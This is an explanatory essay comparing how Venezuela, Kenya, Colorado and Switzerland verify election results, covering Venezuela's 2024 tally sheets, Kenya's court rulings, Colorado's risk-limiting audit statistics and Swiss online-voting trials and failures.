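The National Electoral Council runs Venezuela's elections. The constitution makes it an independent branch of government, and the legislature is supposed to choose its five members, but the supreme court has several times appointed them instead. Two of the five members who took office in 2021 came from the opposition. In 2023 the council's majority resigned with five years of their terms left, and the two opposition members were forced out with them. The council's new president, Elvis Amoroso, had been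 comptroller general, an office that can bar people from running for election. In June 2024 a member considered close to the opposition said the council had not met for more than two months and that Amoroso was making decisions alone.

Government opponents had an older reason to distrust the council. In 2003 and 2004 more than three million people signed petitions for a referendum on removing President Hugo Chávez, Maduro's predecessor. The council gave copies of the signed forms to Luis Tascón, a legislator who supported Chávez, and he put the signers' names online. Officials used the list, and a larger database based on it, to deny people jobs and services. Chávez came close to admitting this in 2005, when he said the time had come to bury the list.

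The economist Chang-Tai Hsieh and three colleagues later matched the petition signers to household surveys and found that, after the government circulated the list, signers' earnings fell by about 5% and their employment rate fell by 1.3 percentage points. These are averages over millions of people, most of whom did not work for the state, so the effect was probably much larger for the people officials singled out.

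People who had lost a job for signing a petition had reason to fear that a voting machine wired to a fingerprint scanner might expose their secret votes too. Before the 2005 legislative election, a test showed that someone could use a machine's memory to reconstruct the order in which votes were cast, which the scanner might then link to voters' names. The council withdrew the scanners, but the main opposition parties boycotted the election, and Chávez's allies won every seat.

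### Smartmatic against its own customer

Smartmatic, a company founded by Venezuelan engineers, supplied Venezuela's voting machines from 2004. In July 2017 Maduro held an election for an assembly that would rewrite the constitution. The opposition boycotted it, and the electoral council announced that more than eight million people had voted.

Three days later Smartmatic's chief executive, Antonio Mugica, told reporters in London that the real turnout was at least a million lower. He did not specifically accuse the government of altering the figure, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Voter turnout in Venezuela election was inflated by 1 million* (2017). The council called the statement "irresponsible" and said that it alone held the data, DW reported. This was a poor answer to the accusation that it had misreported the data.

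Smartmatic gave up a customer of 13 years by speaking out, which makes its statement more believable, though it also had business in other countries to protect. But the public had only the company's word for the figure. Scripps News reported that Smartmatic partly blamed the boycott, because parties normally have people checking the results as they come in and the opposition had sent nobody. Tally sheets are of little use for checking a result if every witness who could keep a copy belongs to one side.

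Smartmatic left the country after the dispute, and another company, ExCle, took over. In 2020 a warehouse fire destroyed almost all the old machines, and ExCle and the council built new ones. ExCle also supplied fingerprint systems for the civil registry and for payments at a state bank, so it had more to lose than Smartmatic by criticising the government.

### The count of July 28, 2024

By 2024 the opposition had changed its mind about the machines. Ten university auditors, some chosen by the government's side and some by the opposition's, had read the source code line by line in 2021 and checked the later changes. The opposition told its supporters to trust the machines and to make sure that each one had an opposition witness.

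The government had made most other parts of the election difficult for the opposition. The electoral council would not register María Corina Machado, who had won more than 90% of the vote in the opposition's primary, and a supposed computer fault prevented her replacement from registering. The council finally accepted Edmundo González, a little-known former diplomat. For the first time, it also required party witnesses to be registered to vote at the polling station where they served, which made witnesses harder to recruit. It opened 1,762 new voting centres, nearly all with a single machine, and at least 175 of them were in offices that hand out social benefits.

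Shortly after midnight Amoroso announced that Maduro had won.

| Source of the figures | Polling stations covered | Maduro | González |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council, July 29 | 80% | 5,150,092 (51.2%) | 4,445,978 (44.2%) |
| Council, August 2 | About 97% | 6,408,844 (51.95%) | 5,326,104 (43.18%) |
| Tally sheets published by the opposition | 81.7% | 3,241,461 (30.4%) | 7,156,462 (67.1%) |

The first announcement was suspicious even before anyone compared it with the tally sheets. The two leading candidates' totals and the 462,704 votes for the other candidates added up to 10,058,774. All three numbers were the closest possible whole numbers to exactly 51.2%, 44.2% and 4.6% of that sum. A tenth of a percentage point was about 10,000 votes, so the chance that one candidate's total would be the closest possible to such a rounded percentage was roughly one in 10,000. The chance that two would be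 was about one in 100 million, and the third follows from the other two. The most innocent explanation is that somebody calculated the votes from rounded percentages, but in that case the council did not read out a real count. Amoroso also called Maduro's lead of 704,114 votes irreversible when, according to the council's own later figures, about 2.3 million votes were still uncounted.

Opposition witnesses and volunteers had meanwhile photographed their tally sheets and sent in the pictures. By August 1 the opposition had put more than 24,500 of the 30,026 sheets online, with a table of the results.

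The polling stations whose sheets were missing may not have voted like the rest, since witnesses may have had more trouble getting copies in places loyal to Maduro. The Carter Center therefore calculated the best possible case for Maduro. The missing stations had 3,576,544 registered voters, fewer than González's lead of 3,915,001 votes. If every one of them had voted for Maduro, González would still have won by 50.2% to 47.8%.

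### Whether the sheets were genuine

The calculation is valid only if the sheets are real, and the government said the opposition had forged them. The Carter Center compared 100 random sheets with the opposition's table and found no copying errors. It also examined several paper originals, which were on the council's security paper and had the right codes and signatures. A smaller check for the UN Panel of Experts' *Interim Report* (2024) found all the security features on every sheet it covered. The four UN experts had come at the council's invitation and did not try to verify the vote totals.

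A forger would have needed the names, identity numbers and signatures of the poll workers at each station, which appear on the sheets, as MOE's *Review of tally sheets and electoral documents Venezuela 2024* (2024) points out. The photographs also varied in quality, as one would expect from thousands of people using their own phones. The best evidence may be that neither the government's party nor the council published sheets that gave different results. The party had witnesses too, who were entitled to the same sheets, and the council had the originals, so either could have published a few hundred real ones if the opposition had made up its own.

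A genuine sheet proves what a machine counted, but the paper slips are needed to prove that the count was correct. Carter Center observers saw the close of voting at only seven polling stations, where the checks of the slips went smoothly. The council had scheduled another check for August 2, which would have compared the memories of a random sample of machines with the slips, the sheets and the results received in Caracas. The council cancelled it without giving a reason, along with two other audits.

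Amoroso blamed a cyberattack for delays in the count, and the council later said an attack on its website prevented it from publishing the results. One of the cancelled audits would have examined the network that he said had come under attack. Even without its website, the council could have given the parties the full results on a memory stick. The UN panel knew of no other modern democratic election in which an authority had announced a winner without any detailed results. The Carter Center concluded that the election could not "be considered democratic". Venezuela's foreign minister rejected the UN report as "a series of lies", VOA reported.

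The evidence that the government had captured the council is strong by Carpenter and Moss's standard. Venezuelan law required the council to publish its results, but it never did. Its members had taken office after the government's opponents were pushed out, and nearly all its disputed decisions helped the incumbent president.

### A verification behind closed doors

On July 31 Maduro asked the supreme court to review the election. The court was no more independent than the electoral council, though the request made it look as if he was submitting to a judge. The constitution makes the council responsible for verifying results. The judges did not publish Maduro's complaint or explain how they would examine it.

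The council gave the court documents that it said it could not make public. Videos showed masked staff looking through what appeared to be tally sheets. No opposition witness or independent expert was present, and the court did not disclose how it had chosen the sheets or whether anyone had guarded them beforehand. On August 22 the court declared that Maduro had won. When two minor candidates asked it to annul the ruling, it replied that the matter was already decided.

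An independent court could have settled the dispute in days by ordering the council to publish its tally sheets and letting both parties submit their own copies. Where two copies disagreed, the court could have sent for the box of slips, which the army was guarding.

More than 1,500 people were under arrest by late August, according to the Venezuelan rights group Foro Penal, and González fled to Spain in September. The sheets still had some effect. CBS News reported that in October a Carter Center expert defended them before the Organization of American States and said that even the ruling party knew the truth. Many governments refused to recognise Maduro's victory, but he stayed in power until January 2026, when American forces seized him and took him to New York to face drug charges. His vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, took over instead of González.

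### Kenya's paper forms

Kenyans vote on paper, and officials count the ballots at the polling station. They write the presidential result on a Form 34A, which the parties' agents sign and copy. Officials in each constituency add up these results on a Form 34B, and the national commission adds up the constituency totals.

Kenyans had long suspected that vote totals changed on the way to Nairobi. After the December 2007 election, the head of the electoral commission said he did not know who had won, and more than 1,100 people died in the violence that followed. A new constitution in 2010 created a Supreme Court and gave it 14 days to decide any challenge to a presidential result. A commission of judges, lawyers and others nominates the court's judges, so the president cannot choose them alone.

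Parliament later required the election commission to send polling-station results electronically and publish the forms online. For the August 2017 election, the commission bought tablets from the French company Safran. The tablets identified voters by their fingerprints. After the count, officials used them to type in the totals and photograph the signed form, so anyone could check the totals against the form. About a week before the vote, people found the tortured body of Chris Msando, the commission's technology manager, who was in charge of this system.

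### Why the court annulled the 2017 election

The commission declared that President Uhuru Kenyatta had beaten Raila Odinga by 54.3% to 44.7%, a lead of about 1.4 million votes. International observers, including a Carter Center mission co-led by former American secretary of state John Kerry, had praised the conduct of the vote and urged anyone unhappy with the result to go to court. Odinga did, and on September 1 the court voted four to two to annul the election, the first time a court in Africa had overturned a presidential election.

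The judges found that the commission had declared Kenyatta the winner before it had all the polling-station forms. They did not find that he had lost. During the count, the commission had shown running totals on its website without the forms to support them, and its lawyers told the court these numbers were only "statistics". The commission also said that about 11,000 polling stations lacked good enough mobile coverage to send a form. The court replied that the commission had known this in advance and could have sent its officials to the nearest place with a signal. The court's registrar examined the forms and found that some constituency forms lacked watermarks, serial numbers or signatures.

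The dispute over its servers hurt the commission's case most. Odinga's lawyers claimed someone had entered the system and changed the results. The court ordered the commission to give both sides and independent experts read-only access to the servers and their logs. The commission released some of the information but did not provide the access the court had ordered, saying it had to protect the system's security. The majority concluded that somebody had broken into the system, that officials had interfered with the data themselves, or that they had bungled the transmission and would not admit it.

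The judges inferred this, since they had not seen the logs. But if courts could not draw such inferences, an election authority could defeat any challenge by withholding the evidence. The commission's secrecy counted against it in the ruling, whereas Venezuela's council faced no legal consequences for its secrecy a few years later.

The case also depended on how to read one sentence of the Elections Act, under which courts could not void an election if it had followed the principles of the constitution and the law, "or" if the breaches had not affected the result. The majority read this to mean that a challenger could win by proving either a serious breach of principle or an effect on the result. Since the constitution requires transparent and verifiable elections, Odinga did not need to show that the failures had changed the winner.

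### The case against annulling

Justices Jackton Ojwang and Njoki Ndung'u dissented. Ojwang saw no solid evidence that the irregularities had affected the outcome, and thought a court should not cancel millions of votes without it. Ndung'u examined the forms herself and found that many of the alleged defects were not there. She considered the paper forms the real record and the electronic system only a quick way to send them, so if transmission failed, the remedy was to go back to the paper.

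The evidence about who won favours the dissenters. The Elections Observation Group, a coalition of Kenyan nonprofits, had sent observers to about 1,700 randomly chosen polling stations. It estimated from the results there that Kenyatta had 54% of the vote, with a margin of error of about two points. Odinga's agents were entitled to copies of the forms, but unlike Venezuela's opposition in 2024, his coalition never produced a full set that showed him winning.

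Kenyatta probably did get more votes, though the sample came from outside the commission, which had a legal duty to prove the result itself and more than 40,000 signed forms to prove it with. The majority's ruling was hard on Kenyatta's voters, who had done nothing wrong. But letting the result stand would have shown the commission that it could ignore the law on publishing forms and a direct order from the Supreme Court if the official lead was large enough.

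### A rerun with one real candidate

Kenyatta said he would obey the ruling, but he called the judges crooks and promised to "revisit" the matter. The court had ordered a new election within 60 days, and the same commission had to run it. Odinga demanded that the commission replace senior officials and its suppliers. Its response did not satisfy him, so he withdrew on October 10 and told his supporters to stay at home.

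A week later one of the commissioners, Roselyn Akombe, fled to New York and resigned, saying the commission was under political siege. Its chair, Wafula Chebukati, said he could not guarantee a credible vote. On the day before the rerun, the Supreme Court was due to hear a request to postpone it, but only two judges came and the law required five. The night before the hearing, gunmen had shot and wounded the driver of the deputy chief justice, Philomena Mwilu.

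Kenyatta won the rerun on October 26 with 98% of the vote. Turnout was about 39%, compared with almost 80% in August, and protests prevented any voting in four western counties where Odinga was popular. The court upheld this result unanimously in November. The annulment therefore replaced a result that many Kenyans doubted with one from an election that many refused to take part in. The court had no power to ensure that the rerun had a second candidate, or a commission that both sides trusted within 60 days.

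Kenyatta's allies in parliament also rewrote the rule that the Supreme Court had used to annul his win in the first election. Under their amendment, a court could annul an election only if officials had both broken the law's principles and affected the result. The High Court struck this down, with several other changes, in April 2018.

### The forms go online in 2022

In 2022 the commission finally posted the forms as they arrived, and images from nearly all of the 46,229 polling stations were on its website within days. News organisations and the parties started adding up the results themselves. Kenyatta could not run again, and he supported Odinga, his old rival, against his own deputy, William Ruto.

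Ruto won 50.49% of the vote and Odinga 48.85%. A candidate needs more than half to avoid a second round, and Ruto cleared that threshold by only about 70,000 votes. The Elections Observation Group's sample put him at 50.7%, but with a margin of error of about two points, so only the full set of forms could show whether he had a majority.

Minutes before Chebukati announced the result, four of the seven commissioners walked out and disowned it. They called the last stage of the count "opaque", and the next day they pointed out that the announced percentages added up to 100.01%. They said the extra 0.01% represented about 142,000 votes, but it was about 1,400 and came from rounding. Chebukati accused senior security officials of pressing him to change the result or force a second round.

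Odinga went to court again. His side claimed that people had intercepted the forms on their way to the website and altered them. Some suspicion fell on Smartmatic, which now supplied Kenya's election technology. Police had detained three of its Venezuelan employees at Nairobi's airport a few weeks before the vote.

The court could test these claims in ways that had been impossible in 2017. It had ballots recounted at 15 polling stations and had its registrar supervise an inspection of the forms and servers. There were no significant differences between the forms on the website and the paper originals. Some of the computer logs that were supposed to show a Smartmatic employee tampering with results came from the 2017 election, and others were forgeries. On September 5 all seven judges upheld Ruto's victory.

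The judges held that the power to verify the result belonged to the whole commission, so Chebukati had been wrong to shut his colleagues out of it. But the four commissioners had brought no document showing that anyone had changed a vote, and the court refused to annul an election over what it called a "boardroom rupture". Because the polling-station forms were already public, a majority of Kenya's commissioners could not overturn the result by walking out, whereas a majority on North Carolina's election board can decide whose ballots count.

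Kenya's handwritten forms were easier to forge than Venezuela's coded sheets, and the Venezuelan opposition proved far more with its sheets than Odinga did with his. But Kenyan judges could order the commission to produce evidence, hold a refusal against it and cancel the result, and the incumbent president obeyed them even though they had ruled against him. An honest court might not have been enough in Venezuela, where Maduro also controlled the army and might have ignored an adverse ruling, but it would at least have left him without a favorable judgment to cite to other governments.

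### Elections due in 2027

Venezuela's government and opposition have started with the judges, agreeing in US-promoted talks in August 2026 to replace the entire supreme court, according to El Universal's *Venezuela acuerda renovar a todos los magistrados del Tribunal Supremo* (2026). The legislature had begun in May to replace only some of the judges and to enlarge the court from 20 to 32, and the agreement restarted that process. Padilla (2026) reported in *AN designa Comité de Postulaciones Judiciales* that in October the legislature unanimously named 12 civil society representatives to the committee that screens candidates. Delcy Rodríguez's brother Jorge is the legislature's president, so who gets the seats will matter more than the committee's make-up.

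The electoral council has changed less. Officials close to the governing movement still ran it in August, when 14 nonprofits asked for a new council by December, according to La Prensa's *Organizaciones instan a renovar el organismo electoral de Venezuela antes de diciembre* (2026). On October 29 Rodríguez promised elections under a "revamped" authority but gave no date. Two weeks later Machado listed a new court, a new council and an election date among the remaining tasks, according to Solórzano's *María Corina Machado pide renovar el TSJ y el CNE* (2026). The politician Juan Carlos Caldera has proposed replacing both bodies before February and electing a president in the third quarter of 2027, according to Runrun.es' *La Conversa* (2026).

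Kenya votes on August 10, 2027. Three of the four commissioners who disowned the 2022 result resigned, and Ruto removed the fourth after a tribunal recommended it. The terms of the commission's other three members ended in January 2023. Disputes over how to choose their successors then left the commission without any members until July 2025, when a new chair, Erastus Ethekon, and six others took office. In the meantime the commission could not hold by-elections, and it missed the constitution's 2024 deadline for reviewing constituency boundaries. None of the seven new commissioners has yet run a presidential election or decided how quickly to put its tally forms online.

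## Colorado's audits and Switzerland's limits on online voting

Colorado and Switzerland require checks before anyone disputes a result, whereas Venezuela's opposition had to gather its own evidence and Kenya's Supreme Court had to order officials to produce theirs. After every statewide election, Colorado officials compare a random sample of paper ballots with the scanners' records, and check more ballots if they find mismatches. Switzerland lets a limited number of people vote online, but a canton (the Swiss equivalent of a state) needs new federal permission to offer online voting in each national vote.

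### How Colorado chooses the ballots

Colorado's audit depends on paper ballots that voters mark by hand. Nearly 95% of the state's voters used mail ballots in November 2026, according to *Colorado certifies November election results; nearly 2.74 million ballots cast* (Brown, 2026). Most counties bought their scanners from Dominion, which also supplies Georgia, but few Coloradans vote on touchscreens, so malicious software has little chance to print the wrong name on a ballot.

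Preparation for the audit starts while counties are still counting. Workers store the ballots in sealed containers, in the order the scanner read them, and list how many ballots each container holds in a ballot manifest. The scanner also records the votes it read on each ballot. The county sends the manifest and these records to the state before anyone knows which ballots the auditors will examine. Otherwise, a dishonest official could correct only the records that auditors were going to check.

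On the thirteenth day after the election, Colorado officials hold a public meeting and roll twenty ten-sided dice to generate a random seed. *Colorado Begins Post-Election Audit of 2025 Coordinated Election* (Colorado Secretary of State, 2025) reports that the roll on November 17, 2025, gave 54023377576816319259. Officials enter the seed into a formula that produces a list of ballots. The list looks random, but the same seed always produces the same list, so anyone can run the state's open-source software with the published seed to confirm that nobody tampered with the draw.

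In each county, an audit board of Democrats and Republicans nominated by the local party chairs then fetches the chosen ballots and enters the votes it sees on the paper. The software compares these entries with the scanner's reading. If the differences could affect who won, the state draws more ballots for another round, and the rounds can continue until people have counted every ballot, as Gigafact's *Are Colorado election audits run solely by Democrats?* (2026) explains. According to Verified Voting, the boards' reports must include images of any ballots that did not match, and if the secretary of state orders a county to correct its results, it must do so before certifying them.

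### How many ballots are enough

The Colorado Secretary of State's *Election Rules* (2024) define the risk limit as the largest chance that an audit fails to detect and correct a wrong outcome. The limit may be at most 5% for a statewide contest and 10% for a countywide one. A 5% limit means that if the machines reported the wrong winner, the audit has at most a 5% chance of stopping before a full hand count corrects the result, not that there is a 5% chance the wrong candidate won.

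The mathematics is easiest to see in ballot polling, a simpler audit than Colorado's in which auditors draw ballots at random and look at them. Mark Lindeman, later Verified Voting's policy director, and the statisticians Philip Stark and Vincent Yates published this version in 2012. Suppose that, according to the machine count, Alice beat Bob with a share *s* of the vote. The auditors start with the number 1. They multiply it by 2*s* for each Alice ballot they draw and by 2(1 − *s*) for each Bob ballot. They accept the result once the number reaches 1 divided by the risk limit, which is 20 for a limit of 5%.

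If Alice's reported share is 55%, each sampled ballot for her multiplies the number by 1.1, and each one for Bob multiplies it by 0.9. After 600 ballots, 330 for Alice and 270 for Bob, the number is just over 20 and the audit can stop. If the sample had contained 320 for Alice and 280 for Bob, the number would be only about 2.7, and the auditors would have to continue.

To see why this limits the risk, suppose the contest was really a tie. Each draw is then equally likely to multiply the number by 2*s* or by 2(1 − *s*), and the average of those two is exactly 1. The number therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets. The gambler's chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, because a higher chance would make the bets worth more than $1 on average. If Bob won, the bets are worse than fair and the chance is smaller. The limit holds however many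 ballots the auditors draw, so they can check the number after each one and stop as soon as it reaches 20. With many ordinary statistical tests, stopping as soon as the result looked favorable would raise the chance of error above the stated limit.

The expected size of the sample comes from taking logarithms, which turn the multiplications into additions. The number has to grow from 1 to 20, and the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. When the reported share is correct, each ballot adds on average

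*s* ln(2*s*) + (1 − *s*) ln(2(1 − *s*)).

For *s* = 0.55 this is about 0.005, so the audit needs roughly 3 ÷ 0.005, or 600 ballots. For *s* = 0.51 it is about 0.0002, and the audit needs about 15,000. Shrinking Alice's lead to a fifth, from ten points to two, makes the sample 25 times as large. The size of the electorate makes little difference unless the sample is a large part of it.

If Bob really won, the number tends to shrink towards zero. The test is never used to declare him the winner. Instead, the auditors eventually stop sampling and count all the ballots by hand.

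Colorado's method, ballot comparison, requires checking far fewer ballots than a polling audit. A ballot for the losing candidate supports the reported result in a comparison audit if the scanner also recorded it as a vote for that candidate, because the match shows that the scanner read the ballot correctly. In a polling audit, the same ballot weakens the evidence for the result, even when the result is right. The table gives approximate sample sizes for a 5% risk limit in a two-candidate race, using a standard comparison test and assuming that every ballot checked matches its record.

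| Winner's reported share | Ballot polling | Ballot comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 150 | 30 |
| 55% | 600 | 60 |
| 51% | 15,000 | 310 |
| 50.5% | 60,000 | 620 |

A comparison audit needs a larger sample when it finds mistakes. If one ballot is for Bob but the scanner recorded it for Alice, the auditors have to check roughly twice as many ballots. But the audit is manageable even in very close races. In the North Carolina Supreme Court race that Allison Riggs won by 734 votes, a comparison audit without mismatches would have needed about 47,000 ballots, less than 1% of the total. The formula for ballot polling gives more than 300 million, which is more than were cast, so officials would have had to count every ballot.

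### The audit from 2017 to 2026

Colorado's legislature required these audits in 2009, according to Mueller's *Colorado completes November 7 election audit*, but many counties' old scanners could not produce a record of each ballot. After the November 2017 election, Colorado became the first American state to carry out such an audit statewide. By 2025, 63 of its 64 counties were taking part, according to Boulder County's *2025 Coordinated Post-Election Risk-Limiting Audit (RLA)* (2025). The exception, San Juan, already counts its ballots by hand.

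Colorado set a risk limit of 3% in 2025, stricter than its rules required, and finished the audit three days after rolling the dice. The work for each county is modest. Boulder County had to check 289 ballots for the June 2026 primary, according to its *Official results for 2026 statewide primary election posted* (2026). After the November 2026 election, Secretary of State Jena Griswold announced that the audit had confirmed the results.

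Griswold's office said in 2025 that the audit had never found a discrepancy caused by a voting system that wasn't working as intended (Colorado Secretary of State (2025)). The office is vouching for itself, but outsiders can check much of the claim because the state publishes its original list of every mismatch as well as a version with its staff's explanations. After nine years without a serious fault, Colorado has also had little practice in the hardest part of an audit, which is telling a candidate that a hand count has taken away a victory.

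In November 2026, Republicans in six counties, including Boulder and El Paso, refused to certify the midterm results. Their refusal had no effect because Griswold had already certified the statewide election on November 27 (Robinson, 2026, *Republicans In Colorado refuse to certify midterm results*). Boulder's Republicans complained that the audit "only covered races won by wide margins" and said they could not verify signature checks, system logs, software security or the chain of custody (the record of who had held the ballots).

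The complaint about margins has some merit. The secretary of state, an elected politician, chooses which contests to audit. Thirty ballots might be enough to confirm a 60–40 win, but they provide very little evidence about a one-point race on the same ballot. Colorado automatically recounts the very closest races, though usually by scanner, so some fairly close races don't get a strong check by hand. The state could fix this by always auditing the closest contest in each county, though this would take more work.

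The complaint about software is much weaker than those about signatures and custody. The audit exists so that nobody has to trust the software. Comparing ballots with the machines' records would reveal a fault in the scanners even if nobody had inspected the code, but it cannot check signatures or custody.

### What the statistics take for granted

Under Colorado's rules, an outcome is wrong if a full hand count of the paper ballots would give a different one, so the audit is only as reliable as the paper. In October 2024, someone stole about a dozen mail ballots in Mesa County and voted with them. Signature checks stopped most of them, but three got through, and nobody can find a ballot once it has left its envelope. An audit would have found that those three matched the scanner's records. The same would happen if an official slipped extra ballots into a container, or if a touchscreen printed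 the wrong names and voters did not notice. The manifest helps detect missing or added ballots, but only if workers count the paper themselves instead of copying the number from the voting system.

Paper ballots are of little use as a check on machines if officials can choose which ones to examine. Ohio's rules for the 2004 presidential recount required counties to hand-count a random 3% of ballots, and the rest if the sample did not match the machine count. In Cuyahoga County, which includes Cleveland, election workers secretly counted ballots in advance and picked precincts they knew would match. A jury convicted two of them in 2007, though a judge later granted them a new trial. The workers seem to have wanted to avoid a full hand count, and nobody showed that they had changed the result, but choosing the precincts this way made the sample worthless as a check. Rolling dice at a public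 meeting to select the precincts would have prevented this.

Someone must also be required to act on what an audit finds. Some audits happen only after officials have certified the winner, too late for a bad sample to change the result. Colorado's audit comes before certification and has a fixed rule for when it may stop, so an official could ignore a mismatch only by breaking the rule in public. In Rivest's terms, this makes the system strongly software-independent, since officials can use the paper ballots to correct the result.

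None of this required Colorado to remove its machines. If the scanners fail in one contest, people can count that contest by hand, and the county can decide about the equipment later. Georgia could not separate the recount from the decision about equipment so easily, because its touchscreens also printed the ballots.

### Swiss permission, one vote at a time

Online voting is a much harder test because it has no paper ballot. Swiss citizens usually vote several times a year, mostly by post. Postal voting suits most of them, but ballots can reach citizens abroad too late, and blind voters may need someone else to fill in the paper. Since 2004, 15 cantons have offered online voting to some of their voters in more than 300 trials, according to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *E-Voting*.

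After more than twenty years, online voting in Switzerland is still officially a trial. The Federal Council, the country's seven-member government, gives a canton a basic licence that lasts about two years. The Federal Chancellery, the government's administrative office, must then authorise the canton separately for each national vote, so nobody there can vote online if the Chancellery does nothing. In Georgia, inaction had the opposite effect, and the touchscreens stayed because politicians failed to agree on anything else.

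In August 2015, two months before a national election, the Federal Council refused to let nine cantons use their shared online voting system because of a flaw in how it protected ballot secrecy. The cantons then abandoned the system.

Federal rules also cap the number of online voters at 30% of a canton's electorate and 10% of the national electorate. Citizens abroad and people with a disability that prevents them from voting alone don't count towards these limits. The caps restrict how many votes a single failure can spoil, and they ensure that cantons keep a paper system in regular use for everyone else. Online votes could still easily decide a vote with a margin of one percentage point.

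Switzerland's current online voting system belongs to Swiss Post, the state-owned postal company. A voter receives a sheet in the mail with a different secret code for each possible answer. After the voter picks an answer online, the server sends back the code for the answer it received, and the voter compares it with the sheet. Malicious software on a home computer could change a yes to a no, but it has no access to the code for yes and so cannot display it. A voter who sees the wrong code can stop before confirming and vote on paper instead.

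Those codes check that the vote arrived correctly, and a second set of checks covers the count. Several servers shuffle the encrypted votes in turn so that nobody can connect a vote to a voter. Each server must supply a mathematical proof that it only shuffled the votes and did not replace any. Auditors then check the proofs with separate software. If both sets of checks work, the system is fully verifiable, meaning that someone can detect a change at any stage between the voter's choice and the total.

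### The flaws of 2019

In February 2019 Swiss Post invited hackers worldwide to attack its first fully verifiable system. The researchers Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague found the most serious flaw by reading a leaked copy of the code, which Swiss Post had made available to people who accepted its conditions. The proof of shuffling was unsound because whoever generated the numbers it relied on could know a hidden mathematical relationship between them. With that knowledge, someone running a server could replace votes and still produce a proof that passed.

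In a media release on March 12, the Swiss Federal Chancellery announced the flaw and stressed that it did not let anyone break into the system. This was true but not very reassuring, because the proofs were supposed to protect voters from insiders. The flaw did not affect the older Swiss Post system that four cantons were using, but later that month researchers found another that did, in the codes voters used to check their own votes. Swiss Post withdrew the older system before the May 19 vote.

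The Chancellery had no indication that anyone had manipulated earlier votes. It announced a review of its licensing and certification procedures, which had failed to catch the flaws. In June the Federal Council dropped, for the time being, its plan to make online voting a regular way to vote. Geneva ended its own system at about the same time, mainly because of its cost, which left the country without online voting. Everyone could still vote by post or in person, so the halt caused little difficulty for most people, though it was much harder on citizens abroad.

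The redesign took almost four years. Swiss Post bought the rights to the code from its Spanish supplier, Scytl, and from 2021 published the code and documentation. It also began paying people who reported flaws. The federal government took over commissioning independent reviews from the cantons and their suppliers. The reviewers examine the cryptography, the software, and the operations at Swiss Post and in the cantons, and they also try to break into the system. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Examination of systems* lists the reports it has published since.

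The first reports, in April 2022, found a significant improvement but said that the system needed further work, some of it substantial. The government waited until March 2023 to license three cantons, and in June up to 65,000 people could vote online, as SwissCommunity's *Finally a fresh attempt at e-voting* reported. Unlike TNO's reports on the Dutch machines, the Swiss reviews are public, and a researcher who disagrees with them can look at the same code.

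### Basel's 2,048 lost votes

On March 8, 2026, the canton of Basel-Stadt could not decrypt its online votes because the PIN-protected USB sticks needed to unlock the electronic ballot box did not work. Swissinfo's *E-voting debacle in Basel* (2026) put the number of lost votes at 2,048. Most of Basel's eligible online voters lived abroad, and the others had disabilities. The margins in that day's national votes were too wide for the lost votes to change the results.

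Swissinfo (2026) reported that the failure did not involve the system that Swiss Post supplies to the other cantons. That mattered for deciding whether those cantons could continue online voting, but it made no difference to the people who lost their votes. Nobody had changed a vote, and everyone knew exactly how many were missing. But the encryption that kept the votes secret in Basel also prevented officials from counting them. There were no paper ballots to count instead, just as there had been none in Carteret County, North Carolina, in 2004.

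A paid review had not prevented the failure. In a report dated two months before it, the security company Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland had examined for the Chancellery whether cantons including Basel met the federal rules. Publishing Swiss Post's code would not have helped much either, since the problem lay with equipment that Basel itself was using. Members of the cantonal parliament later asked why there was no backup and whether a close vote would have had to be repeated.

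The power to stop trials did work. Within two days Basel suspended its trials until at least the end of 2026 and ordered an outside investigation. Prosecutors opened a criminal case. The Chancellery authorised the other three cantons running trials for the June vote only after they had reviewed their procedures and added safeguards. The caps and stages had also limited the damage. Basel-Stadt documents from 2025 describe a plan to extend online voting to 30% of the canton's voters, and many more people would have lost their votes if the sticks had failed after that extension.

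One of the affected voters, a Swiss citizen living in Alsace, complained. The Basel government agreed that it had violated her political rights, but she also wanted it to say whether officials had failed in their duty of care. The Federal Supreme Court declared her appeal inadmissible in November because she had already got the finding she asked for, according to Inside IT's *Kantone weiten Tests von E-Voting aus* (2026). So the court did not consider who was at fault.

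A motion in Basel's parliament, Grosser Rat Basel-Stadt's *Anzug betreffend Abstimmungsmöglichkeiten für Menschen mit einer Behinderung und Auslandsschweizer Stimmberechtigte* (2026), pointed out that suspending online voting had left people with disabilities, especially blind people, without their way of voting independently. American disability groups made the same argument for paperless touchscreens. That argument is a good reason to develop an accessible way to vote on paper before the next failure, rather than to keep using a system that has just lost everybody's votes.

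Hackers who attacked Swiss Post's online voting system in its annual test reported six flaws and received 38,000 francs, according to Netzwoche's *Ethische Hacker finden 6 Bugs im E-Voting-System der Post* (2026). None of the flaws was critical, though Swiss Post rated one as high-risk. Such tests are useful, but neither of the two failures that stopped online voting in Switzerland, the one in 2019 and the one involving USB sticks in Basel, was a break-in.

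### What voters can check for themselves

Walter Thurnherr, who oversaw the restart as federal chancellor, said in 2023 that people could detect attempts to hack the system "with a high degree of certainty". Critics ask which people could do this. A voter can compare two codes, but only a specialist can judge whether the proof of a shuffle is sound. In 2019 the proof was unsound, and even the specialists who certified the system had missed the flaw.

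Two members of parliament, Franz Grüter of the right-wing Swiss People's Party and Balthasar Glättli of the Greens, backed a popular initiative that year to ban online voting. It would have allowed legislators to lift the ban only if voters could check the essential steps without special knowledge, almost the same condition Germany's Constitutional Court had set for voting machines. The campaigners gave up collecting signatures in 2020, during the pandemic. After the Basel failure, both men were again among the critics of online voting.

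Even for the simple part, the voter has to find the sheet, compare the codes and know what to do if they differ. Most people in the Michigan experiment did not notice a wrong name on a printed ballot, and a wrong code is hardly easier to notice. A fake website might persuade some voters to skip the comparison. Voters also have to trust whoever prints the sheets, because anyone who knew the codes and controlled a voter's computer could change the vote and still display the code the voter expected.

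Defenders of online voting can reply that postal voting isn't transparent either. A Swiss citizen who mails a ballot from Brazil can't tell whether it arrived, while an online voter gets a code back. A voter who gets the wrong code also has better evidence than a Georgian who says that a touchscreen printed the wrong name, because the sheet of codes came from the canton. These are good arguments for offering online voting to people abroad, whose alternative is poor, but they are much less convincing for someone who lives near a polling station, where any neighbour can understand how people count paper ballots.

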